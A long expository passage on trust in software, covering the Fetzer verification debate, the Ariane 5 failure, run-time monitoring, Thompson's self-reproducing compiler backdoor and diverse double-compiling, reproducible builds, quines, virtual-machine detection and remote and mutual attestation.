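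The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, who with two colleagues had written one of the original letters of protest, returned to the dispute in 2025 with *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He argues that Fetzer's reasoning works only against somebody who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. His example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers have verified all its functions. They still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the system's speed, its behaviour with other software, and whether its interface does what they intended. Paulson adds that bugs do not seem to turn up in the verified code itself, which is good evidence that verification works.

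Fetzer is right that a proof about a program establishes what a physical computer will do only on the assumption that the computer follows the program, and that people have to support that assumption with evidence. His conclusion that verification is impossible holds only if verification means an absolute guarantee, which the ten researchers said they weren't seeking. In an online discussion, Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which is very close to Barwise's view.

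### The loss of Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first launch, on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board traced the loss to software that had worked well on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

The software was part of the inertial reference system, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's orientation and movement. The main computer used these measurements to steer the engine nozzles. For safety, the rocket carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby.

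Before launch, the software's alignment routine establishes which way is down and which way is north, assuming that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, the designers let it keep running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch crew could resume it without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The crew used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

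| Seconds after the command to ignite the main engine | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The inertial units enter flight mode |
| About 7 | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The standby unit stops |
| About 36.75 | The active unit stops |
| About 39 | The rocket begins to break up |
| 47 | The alignment routine would have ended |

The routine calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and after about 30 seconds of flight the value exceeded that limit. The processor detected the error and shut itself down, as its specification required.

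The standby unit stopped first. The active unit failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data, swinging the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and air pressure tore it apart.

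Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause one during conversion. They protected four of them and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent. They reasoned that these three values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but the project partners had agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the inertial system's specification.

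Both processors worked properly and ran the code the designers had written. The failure came from conditions that the code's design had not allowed for, and it got worse when the receiver misread a diagnostic message as flight data. Paulson remarks that a computer can behave like a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. The horizontal bias had a similar threshold, and exceeding it even slightly stopped the processor.

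The software detected a real problem, but its error handling made the problem much worse. Lions attributes this to a culture in the Ariane program of planning only for random hardware failures. If a processor reports an error because a component has broken, switching the processor off is sensible, since the other unit is almost certainly fine. The designers built the response on this assumption, so the software treated every error as a sign of broken hardware.

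The timing of the two errors was evidence against that explanation. Suppose each unit fails at random once in 1,000 hours (an invented figure). After one unit fails, the chance that the other will fail at random within the next 72 milliseconds, the length of one data cycle, is about 1 in 50 million. Two failures so close together point strongly to a shared cause. But each unit shut down because of its own error, and the specification did not require the system to compare the two errors.

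Smith is right that a simulation compares a program only with a model, but Ariane 5 suggests that this model can be better than the one the program's designers relied on. Engineers had already calculated the rocket's trajectory, whereas the moon over Thule came as a surprise. The project simulated many complete flights, but it replaced the inertial units with software imitations. Lions says that a ground test of a real unit with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the problem. After the accident, the board reproduced the failure in a simulation that used the actual trajectory.

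### Assumptions that a program can test while it runs

Lions recommends that reviewers identify every implicit assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives, and check these assumptions against the conditions of use. Reviewers do this before a flight, but programmers can also write many assumptions into the program as conditions that it tests while it runs. Computer scientists call this run-time monitoring. A monitor needs a condition to evaluate and a response if it is false. The following table gives some conditions that designers could have written for Ariane 5 and Thule.

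| Assumption | Condition to test | Possible response if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The rocket is standing still during alignment | Lift-off has not happened | Stop the alignment routine and keep measuring the flight |
| The horizontal bias fits into 16 bits | The value is between −32,768 and 32,767 | Use the nearest value that fits, mark it as unreliable and continue |
| The main computer is receiving flight data | The message carries a label for flight data | Ignore the message and use the last good measurement |
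| An object that crosses both fans is a missile | It crosses from one to the other quickly | Report an unidentified object |

The moon took 20 minutes to move from the lower fan to the upper one. Wright gives the flight time of a ballistic missile as about 30 minutes, so a real missile would hardly have spent 20 of them between the fans. A condition on the crossing time could have ruled out the moon as a missile even if nobody had thought of the moon when writing it. That is an advantage over a list of exceptions, which has to grow each time something new causes a false alarm.

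The processor on Ariane 5 already tested the condition in the table's second row, so better detection would not have saved the rocket without a better response to the error. Lions recommends that a sensor never stop sending its best available data, and that engineers confine an error to the task in which it occurs. An error in the alignment routine would then have ended only that routine, which served no purpose after lift-off.

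However, designers can write conditions only for assumptions they are aware of. Smith illustrates this with a contract for a refrigerator. The contract might require an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, but the customer could put a switched-on toaster inside, run the refrigerator upside down or take it into space. Nobody could list all the circumstances the contract takes for granted. Designers can't list all of a program's assumptions either, so some changes will violate an assumption without making any of the written conditions false.

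### Watching the inputs for a change

A program can detect some of these changes by comparing the statistics of its inputs with a record of what they normally look like. It doesn't need a theory of what might go wrong. Smith's drug program gives a simple example, though all the figures here are invented.

Suppose that the program receives each patient's weight from an electronic scale. In the past the weights have averaged 70 kg, with a standard deviation of 15 kg. Single weights vary too much to reveal a small change, so the program averages them in groups of 25. The standard deviation of such an average is 15 divided by the square root of 25, or 3 kg. The program raises an alarm if the average differs from 70 by more than twice that amount:

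$$|\bar{x}-70| > 2\times\frac{15}{\sqrt{25}} = 6$$

If nothing has changed, about 4.6% of groups, or 1 in 22, trigger a false alarm. If the scale wears out and shows every patient as 9 kg too light, the averages cluster around 61 kg. About 84% of them then fall below 64 kg, which sets off the alarm.

Larger groups make the detector more accurate but slower. With 100 patients, the standard deviation of the average is 1.5 kg. If the program raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds 4.5 kg, false alarms fall to about 1 group in 370, and the detector catches the worn scale more than 99.8% of the time. But up to 100 patients may receive too small a dose before the alarm.

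An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The average would fall in the same way if the scale were accurate and the hospital had begun admitting lighter patients, and then the doses would be right. A program that always treated the drop as a scale error and added 9 kg to each weight would repeat the mistake of Ariane 5's error handling. A nurse could find out which had happened by putting a known weight on the scale.

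Some changes don't affect the average. If the hospital began admitting more children and more very heavy adults, the average might stay at 70 kg while the spread increased, so the program would have to monitor the spread too. Monitoring more statistics helps as long as the change affects the weights in some way.

Suppose instead that the hospital changes its supplier, and each millilitre of the drug now contains 20 mg instead of 10. The program prescribes 1 mg per kilogram, so it still gives a 70 kg patient 7 millilitres. That is now 140 mg instead of 70, and every other patient's dose doubles too. The change doesn't affect the patients' weights, so the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is zero. The detector still raises an alarm for 4.6% of groups, and no other statistic of the weights would do better.

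Smith mentions a similar problem with some traffic lights, which detect waiting vehicles with metal detectors under the road. Bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger the detectors, so the controller receives the same signal when a cyclist is waiting as when the road is empty. No analysis of that signal will reveal the cyclist, but a push button or a camera could.

The drug program also needs an input that depends on the drug. A barcode reader could supply the concentration printed on the bottle, but the program would then depend on the label being right. A blood test after each dose would measure the drug's effect. Smith describes this kind of feedback in an industrial robot, which can use video or force sensors to check whether its arm has closed on the part its model predicted. He adds that learning from feedback requires the chance to recover from minor mistakes. The first patient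 to have the blood test would already have received the double dose.

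## A compiler that reproduces a hidden change in itself

The processors on Ariane 5 ran the designers' code after a program called a compiler had translated it. Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C. The compiler translates it into machine code, the numbers that a processor executes, and stores them in a file called a binary. Anyone who checks a program by reading its source code relies on the compiler to have translated it faithfully.

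Developers often write a compiler in the language that it translates. To compile a new version of a C compiler written in C, they need a C compiler that already works, and the previous version is the obvious choice. They often then compile the new version again with itself. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) explains that this second step lets the compiler benefit from its own latest speed improvements. Each compiler binary is therefore the product of a long series of earlier binaries.

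### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), that something can pass down this line without appearing in the source code. He began with a harmless example. C programmers write a backslash and a letter for certain unprintable characters, such as \n for a new line. Suppose they want to add \v for the vertical tab, whose character code is 11.

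The natural way to add \v to the compiler is to write an instruction in its source code that returns '\v' when the input contains a backslash followed by a v. The old compiler rejects this because \v isn't yet part of the language, so the programmers write 11 in place of '\v', compile the source code and install the result. They can then put '\v' back and compile again, because the installed compiler translates \v as 11. The number 11 no longer appears in that part of the source code, but every later binary still contains it.

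Thompson used the same mechanism to hide a change that was not harmless:

1. He added code to the compiler that detected when it was compiling the Unix login program and inserted an extra password that only he knew. Anybody who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this.
2. He added more code that detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both additions into the result. For this he used the fact that a program can contain a copy of its own text.
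3. He compiled the altered source code with the normal compiler and installed the binary.
4. He removed both additions from the source code.

Whenever someone compiles the clean source code with the installed binary, the new binary contains both additions again. The login program also stays altered, "with no trace in source anywhere", as Thompson put it.

Thompson got the idea from an Air Force report on the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. He tried the altered compiler but never released it publicly. According to *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mistake made the binary one byte longer each time someone recompiled it. Its users noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying stopped working, but Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what had happened. In 2023 the programmer Russ Cox published the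 code with the mistake corrected.

### Two checks that the altered compiler passes

Reading the compiler's source code doesn't reveal the change, because the source code doesn't contain it. Reading the binary could reveal it, but a compiler's machine code is very long, and people need other programs to display it. Wheeler notes that Thompson's attack also subverted the debugger, which programmers use to inspect other programs.

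Another natural check is to recompile the compiler until the output stops changing. Many compiler projects do this routinely and call it the bootstrap test. Let c(s, X) be the binary that compiler X produces from the source code s. Starting with an older compiler m, the programmers compute

$$m_0=c(s,m),\qquad m_1=c(s,m_0),\qquad m_2=c(s,m_1)$$

The first two results, m₀ and m₁, may differ even if nothing is wrong, because the older compiler may choose different machine instructions for the same source code. But both should behave as s describes, so they should produce identical output when they compile s. If those outputs, m₁ and m₂, differ, something is wrong. Programmers find many accidental errors this way.

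If they match, m₁ reproduces itself from s. The clean compiler C does this, but so does the altered compiler A:

$$c(s,C)=C,\qquad c(s,A)=A$$

Both are stable, and which one the programmers end up with depends on which one they started with. The test shows that a compiler is consistent with itself, not that it is correct. Even an accidental error can pass it, for example if the compiler mistranslates a feature of C that its own source code never uses. Thompson's first version would have failed the test because it grew by a byte each time it compiled itself, but the corrected version does not grow.

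### Compiling twice with a different ancestor

The programmer Henry Spencer briefly suggested a way to detect such a change, and Wheeler developed it into a method called diverse double-compiling. It uses a second compiler, T, that does not descend from the suspect one. Let X be the suspect binary, which should be C but may be A.

| Step | Compiler that runs | What it compiles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
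| Preliminary check | X | s | X, whether it is clean or altered |
| First compilation | T | s | B, which behaves like C but consists of different machine code |
| Second compilation | B | s | C |

The tester then compares the last result with X, byte by byte. If X is altered, they differ.

B's output should be identical to C, byte for byte, even though a different compiler produced B. Wheeler explains this with a program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will probably translate it into different machine code, but both versions print 4. The compiler's source code also describes a program with a definite output for each input, and here the output is a binary. In the notation used above, c(s, c(s, T)) = C.

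The second compilation is necessary because X and B have different machine code even when both are clean. No general procedure can decide whether two different binaries always behave the same way, but any computer can compare two files byte by byte. If X came from an older version with different source code, T compiles that older source first, and the result then compiles s.

Wheeler formally proves that the method works under certain assumptions. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. T doesn't have to be deterministic, but it must translate s correctly, including any non-standard language features that s uses. Neither T nor the computers and tools used for the test may contain hidden code that affects the result. T could be slow, or even insert extra passwords into other programs, as long as it translates s correctly.

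T is a weaker check the more likely it is to contain the same alteration. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that programs written separately to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that they studied accidental errors, whereas a change that reproduces itself takes deliberate and clever programming, so two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same one by chance. An attacker could still plant it in both, but the defender can choose T after the attack, repeat the test with several compilers, or write a new one in secret.

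If X and C match, X is the binary that the source code describes. The source code may still contain errors or malicious instructions, so somebody has to read it, but what they find now applies to the binary too. Wheeler also warns that an attacker could add a malicious change to one version's source code and remove it from the next. The change could then survive in later binaries, so the safest policy is to test every release before using it to compile anything.

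### What Wheeler found with four compilers

Wheeler first tested the Tiny C Compiler, tcc, using the much larger GNU C compiler, GCC, as T. The results didn't match at first because of two accidental flaws in tcc. It chose unnecessarily long forms of some instructions, and it stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so those bytes depended on what was already in memory. After Wheeler changed the source code to avoid both problems, the results matched exactly.

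Wheeler then tested two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately altered. Both could reproduce themselves from the correct source code, so both would have passed the bootstrap test. Diverse double-compiling confirmed the correct one and exposed the altered one. The bytes that differed included code that looked for a login program, which a correct compiler doesn't need.

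The fourth compiler was GCC itself, version 3.0.4, with a compiler from Intel as T. The first attempt failed again, not because of tampering but because GCC's build procedure copied one library from the first compilation instead of recompiling it. The result therefore contained code from two compilers. With the procedure corrected, the binaries were identical.

Wheeler had built this GCC binary for the test because the Linux distribution Fedora had not kept enough information to recreate the one it supplied. The experiment therefore shows that the method works on a large compiler, but not that the copies of GCC in use at the time were clean. It also shows that a mismatch, like the alarm from the drug program's scale, means that something differs from what the tester assumed. Only examining the differences can show whether the cause is malicious.

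### Builds that anyone can repeat

Repeating a compilation often produces different bytes for trivial reasons. The binary may contain the time of compilation or the name of the folder used. Reproducible Builds (2026) is a project that removes such differences so that independent people can compile the same source code and compare the results. If an intruder has tampered with one of their computers, its binary will differ from the others.

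Progress has been fastest in Linux distributions, which manage thousands of software packages centrally. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian must ship reproducible packages. Its software now blocks new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that have stopped being reproducible. Other existing packages that fail may stay for now, and developers can ask for exceptions. Holger Levsen's *reproduce.debian.net* (2026) reports that independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of the next release's packages for ordinary PC processors.

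Elsewhere the results are weaker. Google has started a project called OSS Rebuild, which recompiles packages from public collections (Reproducible Builds, 2025). A study of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, found that only 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's results were identical to the published files, and only 15.4% of another tool's. When differences that should not matter were ignored, 60.2% to 78.9% of rebuilds from equivalent source code counted as equivalent. This is useful, but the result then depends on which differences the tool ignores, whereas an exact comparison needs no such judgment.

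Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app collection F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. They could rebuild 83%, and 94% of those were still identical. Missing components caused most of the failures.

Even if every rebuilt package matched the original, that would not expose Thompson's compiler. If everyone compiles the login program with the same altered compiler, their altered results match and nobody sees a problem. The Debian rebuilds that Levsen describes recreate the original build environment, including its compiler. They remove the need to trust the person or computer that built a package, but users must still trust the shared compiler, the source code and the hardware.

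### Starting from 357 bytes

A more radical approach is to build software without starting from an existing compiler binary. In 2023 the Linux distribution GNU Guix began building its software from a 357-byte binary, as GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* explains. This program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes, ignoring comments. For example, it turns the digits 58 into a single byte, which a PC processor executes as an instruction to fetch a value from the stack, a part of memory.

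Hex0 can also produce itself from its own source code, but as with Thompson's compiler, this shows only that it is consistent. The better reason to trust it is that a person can check all 357 bytes against the commented source by hand, using a list of the processor's instructions.

Hex0 builds a series of slightly more capable translators, ending with a simple C compiler called M2-Planet. M2-Planet builds Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler, and Mes builds a version of tcc. Starting with tcc, Guix builds old versions of GCC and then the compilers that build the rest of the system, more than 22,000 packages in all. Someone still has to read the source code at each step, but no step relies on an unexplained older binary for its compiler.

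The trusted base is still much larger than the 357-byte seed, because Guix starts the process with a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes and runs everything on an existing Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Either could in principle alter a file during the build. Wheeler's page describes builder-hex0, an attempt to remove the need for a ready-made kernel. It builds a small kernel from hex0, then uses that kernel to build a C compiler. The page also lists work by Laurent Huberdeau from January 2026, which builds a C compiler and its supporting tools from a standard Unix command shell.

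The two methods can support each other, since a small set of starting programs leaves fewer binaries to test by diverse double-compiling. Developers built Mes on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical binaries each time. Wheeler considers this only limited evidence because the distributions shared many components and the compilers were all versions of GCC. The developers later repeated the test with tcc.

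All these methods require trusting the processor. Thompson warned that a well-hidden change in microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect". Wheeler thinks diverse double-compiling could in principle apply to chips, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. Even good chips have small physical differences, and manufacturers may keep the final layout secret from the chip's own designers.

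## A program that checks its own code and the machine beneath it

Thompson's compiler could copy its hidden change into every new binary because a program can contain its own text. A program could use the same ability to check itself by producing its own text, comparing it with the text the designer wrote and reporting any difference.

### A program that prints itself

It isn't obvious that a program can contain its own text. A program that prints "hello" is longer than the word "hello", because it also contains a print instruction. If a programmer puts a copy of the whole program inside it, the program gets longer and the copy is already out of date. The solution is to store only a template and use it twice, as this line of Python does:

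```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The part in quotation marks is the template, stored in the variable `s`. The expression `s % s` fills in the template with itself. Python replaces `%r` with the template in quotation marks and `%%` with a single percent sign. The result is the complete line, which the program prints. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

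In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, now called the second recursion theorem. Let f be any computable function that takes a program's text and an input. Then there is a program e that does, for every input x, what f does when it receives e's own text along with x:

$$\varphi_e(x)=f(e,x)$$

Here φₑ is the function that e computes. If f returns the text it receives, e is a quine. If f counts the characters in the text, e prints its own length. The lecture notes *self reference* compare this to a machine that has its own description on its tape "for free".

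The proof uses the same trick as the Python line. Moschovakis, in *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem*, gives it in two steps. Let S(t, y) be the text of program t with its first input fixed at y. Choose a program d that takes t and x and computes f(S(t, t), x), and let e be S(d, d). Then

$$\varphi_e(x)=\varphi_d(d,x)=f(S(d,d),x)=f(e,x)$$

In the Python line, the template corresponds to d and `s % s` to S(d, d). Even a program that has its own text can't always predict what it will do, which is a separate limit that comes from logic.

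Logicians have also asked whether an idealized machine could know its own code, where "knowing" a sentence means that the sentence follows from the machine's axioms. William Reinhardt showed that a truthful machine can't know both its own code and that everything it knows is true. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) constructs a machine that knows its code but doesn't know that everything it knows is true. Timothy Carlson had already proved that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code.

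For every number n, Alexander writes a list of axioms that includes, roughly, the claim "program n lists exactly what I know". This claim is false for most n. But a computable procedure can turn any n into a program that lists everything that follows from those axioms, so Kleene's theorem gives an n for which the claim is true.

The machine's claim is true because Alexander chose n to make it true, not because the machine examined itself. A machine with a different n would contain the same kind of claim, but the claim would be false. A program's description of itself can be exact, but its accuracy depends on how somebody built the program.

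### What a matching hash shows

Comparing two long texts is inconvenient, so programs usually compare their hashes. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same hash. The byte total in the divisor program is a much weaker check, since swapping two bytes leaves the total unchanged.

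Suppose a program uses Kleene's method to reconstruct its text and then hashes it. This is a poor check, as a small change to the quine shows:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s); open_valve()
```

The new instruction at the end opens a valve. Because the template is unchanged, the program still prints the original line, without the new instruction, and the hash of that output matches the hash of the original. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program reproduces its own text, but the altered line does not reproduce its own.

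The program could instead read its code from the memory where the machine keeps it. This detects most accidental changes. Suppose the code is 100,000 bytes long and the checking routine takes up 500 of them. If an error changes one byte at random, there is a 99.5% chance that the byte is outside the routine, which then works normally and finds that the hash is wrong. In the other 0.5% of cases, the outcome depends on which byte changed.

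Someone who deliberately alters the program can also alter its checking routine. The altered program can store the original code as data and hash that instead of the code it is running, so its checks produce the same results as the original program's would.

An operator might try to prevent this by sending a new random number each time and asking for the hash of that number followed by the program's text. The program can't replay an old answer, but it can still calculate the new one from the stored copy. A correct answer shows that the program has access to the original text, but not that it is running that text.

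### A machine made of software

Even if a program reads its own code correctly, the machine running it may not be what it appears to be. It may, for example, be a virtual machine, which is a software-controlled duplicate of a real machine. A program called a monitor, or hypervisor, controls the hardware and lets other programs run as if each had its own computer. In 1974 the computer scientists Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out when such a duplicate is possible.

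They required the monitor to keep control of the machine's resources and to let the processor execute harmless instructions directly, so that programs run at nearly full speed. They also required equivalence, meaning that, with two exceptions, any program's behavior under the monitor must be indistinguishable from its behavior on the real machine without it.

To make this precise, they matched each state S of the real machine to a state f(S) of the virtual one. If a program takes the real machine from S₁ to S₂ and halts, it must take the virtual machine from f(S₁) to f(S₂). In their example, the monitor occupies the start of memory and the program's memory follows. If the monitor takes up 1,000 locations, the program's location 5 is really location 1,005. The hardware adds the 1,000 automatically, so a program that stores 48 in location 5 later reads 48 from location 5, as it would on the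 real machine.

Some instructions could reveal the difference. The IBM 360/67, a 1960s mainframe, had an instruction that loaded a physical memory address. A program that could execute it directly would get 1,005 instead of 5. Popek and Goldberg called an instruction sensitive if its result depends on the program's real location or the processor's mode, or if it can change that mode or the memory available to the program.

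Popek and Goldberg called an instruction privileged if the processor stops when an ordinary program attempts it and passes control to the monitor, which can then supply the result the real machine would have given. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades* summarizes their theorem as the requirement that all sensitive instructions be privileged. Popek and Goldberg proved that this is sufficient for a virtual machine but pointed out that it isn't always necessary. The PDP-10, another computer of the time, didn't meet the requirement because one instruction could change the processor's mode without alerting the monitor.

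If equivalence held without exceptions, a program would behave the same on the real machine and the virtual one, so no check from inside could tell them apart. Popek and Goldberg also showed that a monitor that doesn't depend on timing can run under another copy of itself. A program in such a system could not tell how many monitors were running beneath it.

Popek and Goldberg allow two exceptions to the equivalence between a virtual machine and the real one. The first is timing, because the monitor sometimes has to step in, which makes some sequences of instructions take longer. The second is the availability of resources, because the monitor itself takes up space. If the real machine has a million memory locations and the monitor uses 1,000, the program gets 999,000. Popek and Goldberg suggested comparing the virtual machine with a smaller real one, and a program that finds 999,000 locations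 could be running on such a machine. The number is evidence of a monitor only if the program has reliable information about how much memory the hardware should have.

Real virtual machines also differ from the ideal in other ways. Popek and Goldberg's model leaves out devices such as disks and the interrupts that devices use to signal the processor. Developers of modern monitors usually care more about speed and compatibility than about hiding the monitor perfectly, and many monitors identify themselves to the programs they run. For decades, ordinary PC processors had no special support for virtual machines, so monitors needed complicated software to make up for it. Intel and AMD added hardware support in 2005 and 2006.

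A program that detects a virtual machine may still be running where its designer intended, since cloud companies rent out virtual machines and some programs are written for them. If a program finds no sign of a virtual machine, it may be running on real hardware, or on a virtual machine whose differences from real hardware don't affect anything the program has examined.

### Help from outside the program

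An outside observer with a clock can use the timing differences. In timing-based software attestation, the observer sends a device a new random number and asks it to calculate a checksum of its memory that depends on that number. A device that runs altered code and keeps the original code as data can still produce the right checksum, but this takes extra work, so its answer arrives late.

Suppose, for illustration, that an unaltered device answers in 2.0 seconds and an altered one in 2.1. The observer can tell them apart if the connection delay varies by 0.01 seconds, but not if it varies by 0.5 seconds. The observer also has to know exactly which processor the device contains, that nobody can write a faster version of the checksum routine, and that no other computer is helping to compute the answer. These conditions are easier to meet for a device on the observer's desk than for one reached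 over the internet.

Hardware attestation removes the need to measure time. A lower-level part of the machine hashes the code before it runs and signs the hash with a secret key that the code cannot read. Another party, the verifier, checks the signature and compares the hash with an expected value. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give a general description of such systems in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published in 2023 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. They write that claims about a layer of software normally come from the layer below, not from that layer itself.

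In their example, a computer starts from code in read-only memory, which loads a small program called a bootloader, which then loads the kernel of the operating system:

1. The read-only code hashes the bootloader, records the hash where the bootloader cannot change it, and starts the bootloader.
2. The bootloader hashes the kernel, records that hash and starts the kernel.
3. A verifier receives signed evidence that contains both hashes.

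Nothing below the read-only code measures it, so the verifier relies on the manufacturer to vouch for it.

A common way to protect the record is a register that software can extend but not overwrite. To add a new measurement m, the security hardware replaces the register's value r with the hash of r and m together:

$$r_{\text{new}}=H(r_{\text{old}}\,\|\,m)$$

If somebody has altered the bootloader, the register reflects the altered version's hash before its first instruction runs. The altered bootloader can add further measurements, but restoring the register to its expected value would require finding an input with a chosen hash, which is not feasible in practice. This protection holds as long as the software cannot reset the register.

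The self-hashing program failed because the altered code controlled which text was hashed. Here a component beneath the code controls that. But the report covers only the code present when the component measured it, so the recorded hash stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug to take control of the running program. The hash also doesn't show that the code suits its task. Both inertial units on Ariane 5 would have passed this check, because they were running the code their designers had written.

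The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer and its secret keys. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who physically possesses a device can attack it in several ways, so an organization may trust only the machines on its own premises. In 2025 researchers published physical attacks on attesting hardware.

A program can request a signed report about itself, but it has to use the machine whose identity is in doubt to check the signature. An emulator without a genuine key can't produce a valid signature, but it controls every step of the program's calculation, so it can make an invalid signature appear valid. It can't do this to a verifier running on a separate computer.

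The program may still benefit indirectly. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that encrypts a machine learning model and releases the key only to devices that pass attestation. If the key hasn't leaked, the model runs only on approved devices, so the fact that it is running is evidence that the machine is approved. However, the program would need information about this arrangement to use that evidence, and the only source might be a description in its own memory.

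### Two programs that contain each other

A verifier needs an expected hash, which is a problem when two programs have to check each other. Suppose programs A and B exchange confidential data, and each must first confirm what the other is running. Putting B's hash into A changes A's text and therefore A's hash. Putting A's new hash into B then changes B's hash, so the value stored in A is now wrong. Correcting it changes A's hash again, and the updates never end.

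Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, solves this by giving each program the other's source code instead of its hash. The method relies on a version of Kleene's theorem for several programs, which the logician Raymond Smullyan published in 1993. For any two computable functions f₁ and f₂, there are programs e₁ and e₂ such that

$$\varphi_{e_1}(x)=f_1(e_1,e_2,x),\qquad \varphi_{e_2}(x)=f_2(e_1,e_2,x)$$

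Each program can use the exact text of both, and from the other's text it can calculate the expected hash.

Imamura's tool PyReflect produces pairs of Python programs, A and B, that can reconstruct each other's text. The designer writes both programs with a placeholder wherever one needs the other's text. PyReflect then puts the same block of data into both. The block contains the main part of each program and the code that reconstructs their texts. To obtain B's text, A combines the parts that the two programs share with B's name and main part. A second tool, NixReflect, does the same for Nix, a language for describing how to build software. In one test, it turned a 0.9-kilobyte template for two programs into two programs of 3.4 kilobytes each.

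One prototype consists of two Python scripts that use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores measurements and signs reports about them. The exchange works as follows when A checks B, and the scripts then repeat it in the other direction:

1. A reconstructs B's source code, hashes it and calculates the value that B's TPM register should contain.
2. A and B exchange random numbers and set up a shared secret key for the session.
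3. B records the hash of its own file in its TPM, which signs a report of the register's value. The report also includes a hash that ties it to A's random number and to the session.
4. A checks the report and accepts B only if the register contains the value that A calculated.

The prototype uses software imitations of the TPM, which provide no hardware protection. Each script also measures its own file and records the hash in a register that the script can reset. As Imamura points out, a valid signature therefore doesn't show that the hash came from the script that is running. The self-hashing program has the same weakness. In real use, the Linux kernel could measure the script instead and record the result in a register that the script cannot reset.

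The other prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines in Amazon's cloud. The platform measures the finished software image, not the source code. Each enclave therefore has to rebuild the other enclave's image from source and calculate the measurements from the result, which works only if the build is reproducible. The calculated values matched those Imamura had recorded when building the originals. The prototype doesn't include the exchange of signed reports.

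To measure the overhead of rebuilding, Imamura compared this prototype with a version that only hashes the other program's source. The table gives the averages of ten runs for each enclave.

| Time measured | Hash the source | Rebuild the image |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the expected value, enclave 1 | 0.069 seconds | 6.853 seconds |
| Calculating the expected value, enclave 2 | 0.064 seconds | 6.839 seconds |
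| From launch to result, enclave 1 | 1.554 seconds | 8.415 seconds |
| From launch to result, enclave 2 | 1.429 seconds | 8.524 seconds |

Rebuilding took roughly 100 times as long as hashing, but the ratio is imprecise because the hashing times were close to the shortest the setup could measure. Seven seconds is a modest delay, but these enclaves did almost nothing except rebuild each other, and Imamura expects larger programs to take longer.

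One way to avoid the delay is to build the image in advance inside a protected environment, which signs a statement that the image came from the source code. The enclave then only has to check the statement. If the protected environment uses another manufacturer's hardware, that manufacturer becomes part of the trusted base.

Other systems solve the puzzle without exchanging source code. An online notary can store expected hashes that a group of signers has approved, but everyone then has to trust the signers. In a system called MAGE, the programs carry partly completed hashes of one another and finish the calculation themselves. This keeps each program's code private, but no program can tell what code a hash stands for. A third approach is to run the same image on every machine and assign each machine a role, so each can use its own measurement as the expected value for the others. Every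 machine then carries the code for all the roles.

Imamura's programs can also check themselves. A program reconstructs its own source code, rebuilds its image and compares the result with the measurement in its signed report. A match confirms that the deployed image is the one the embedded source describes. Imamura writes that the check catches deployment mismatches and builds that don't give the same result every time, but that it does not defend a program that an attacker has already compromised.

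For example, the check would detect an image built with a different library version from the one the source specifies. It would not detect that an operator had installed last month's version of the program by mistake, because that version contains last month's source code and would match it. If the other program contained the new source, it would refuse the old version. This strictness makes updates laborious, because with the current tools a change to one program changes the data block in all of them, and the operator has to replace them all. Imamura proves that a more careful procedure can limit the replacements to the changed program and those that refer to it, directly or through others.

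If an attacker alters the main part of A but leaves its data block alone, A still reconstructs its original text, just as the altered line of Python did. The attacker can also remove A's comparison with its signed report. But if the platform measures the altered image, the value in the report won't match the one B calculates from its own copy of A's source, so B will refuse to send any data.

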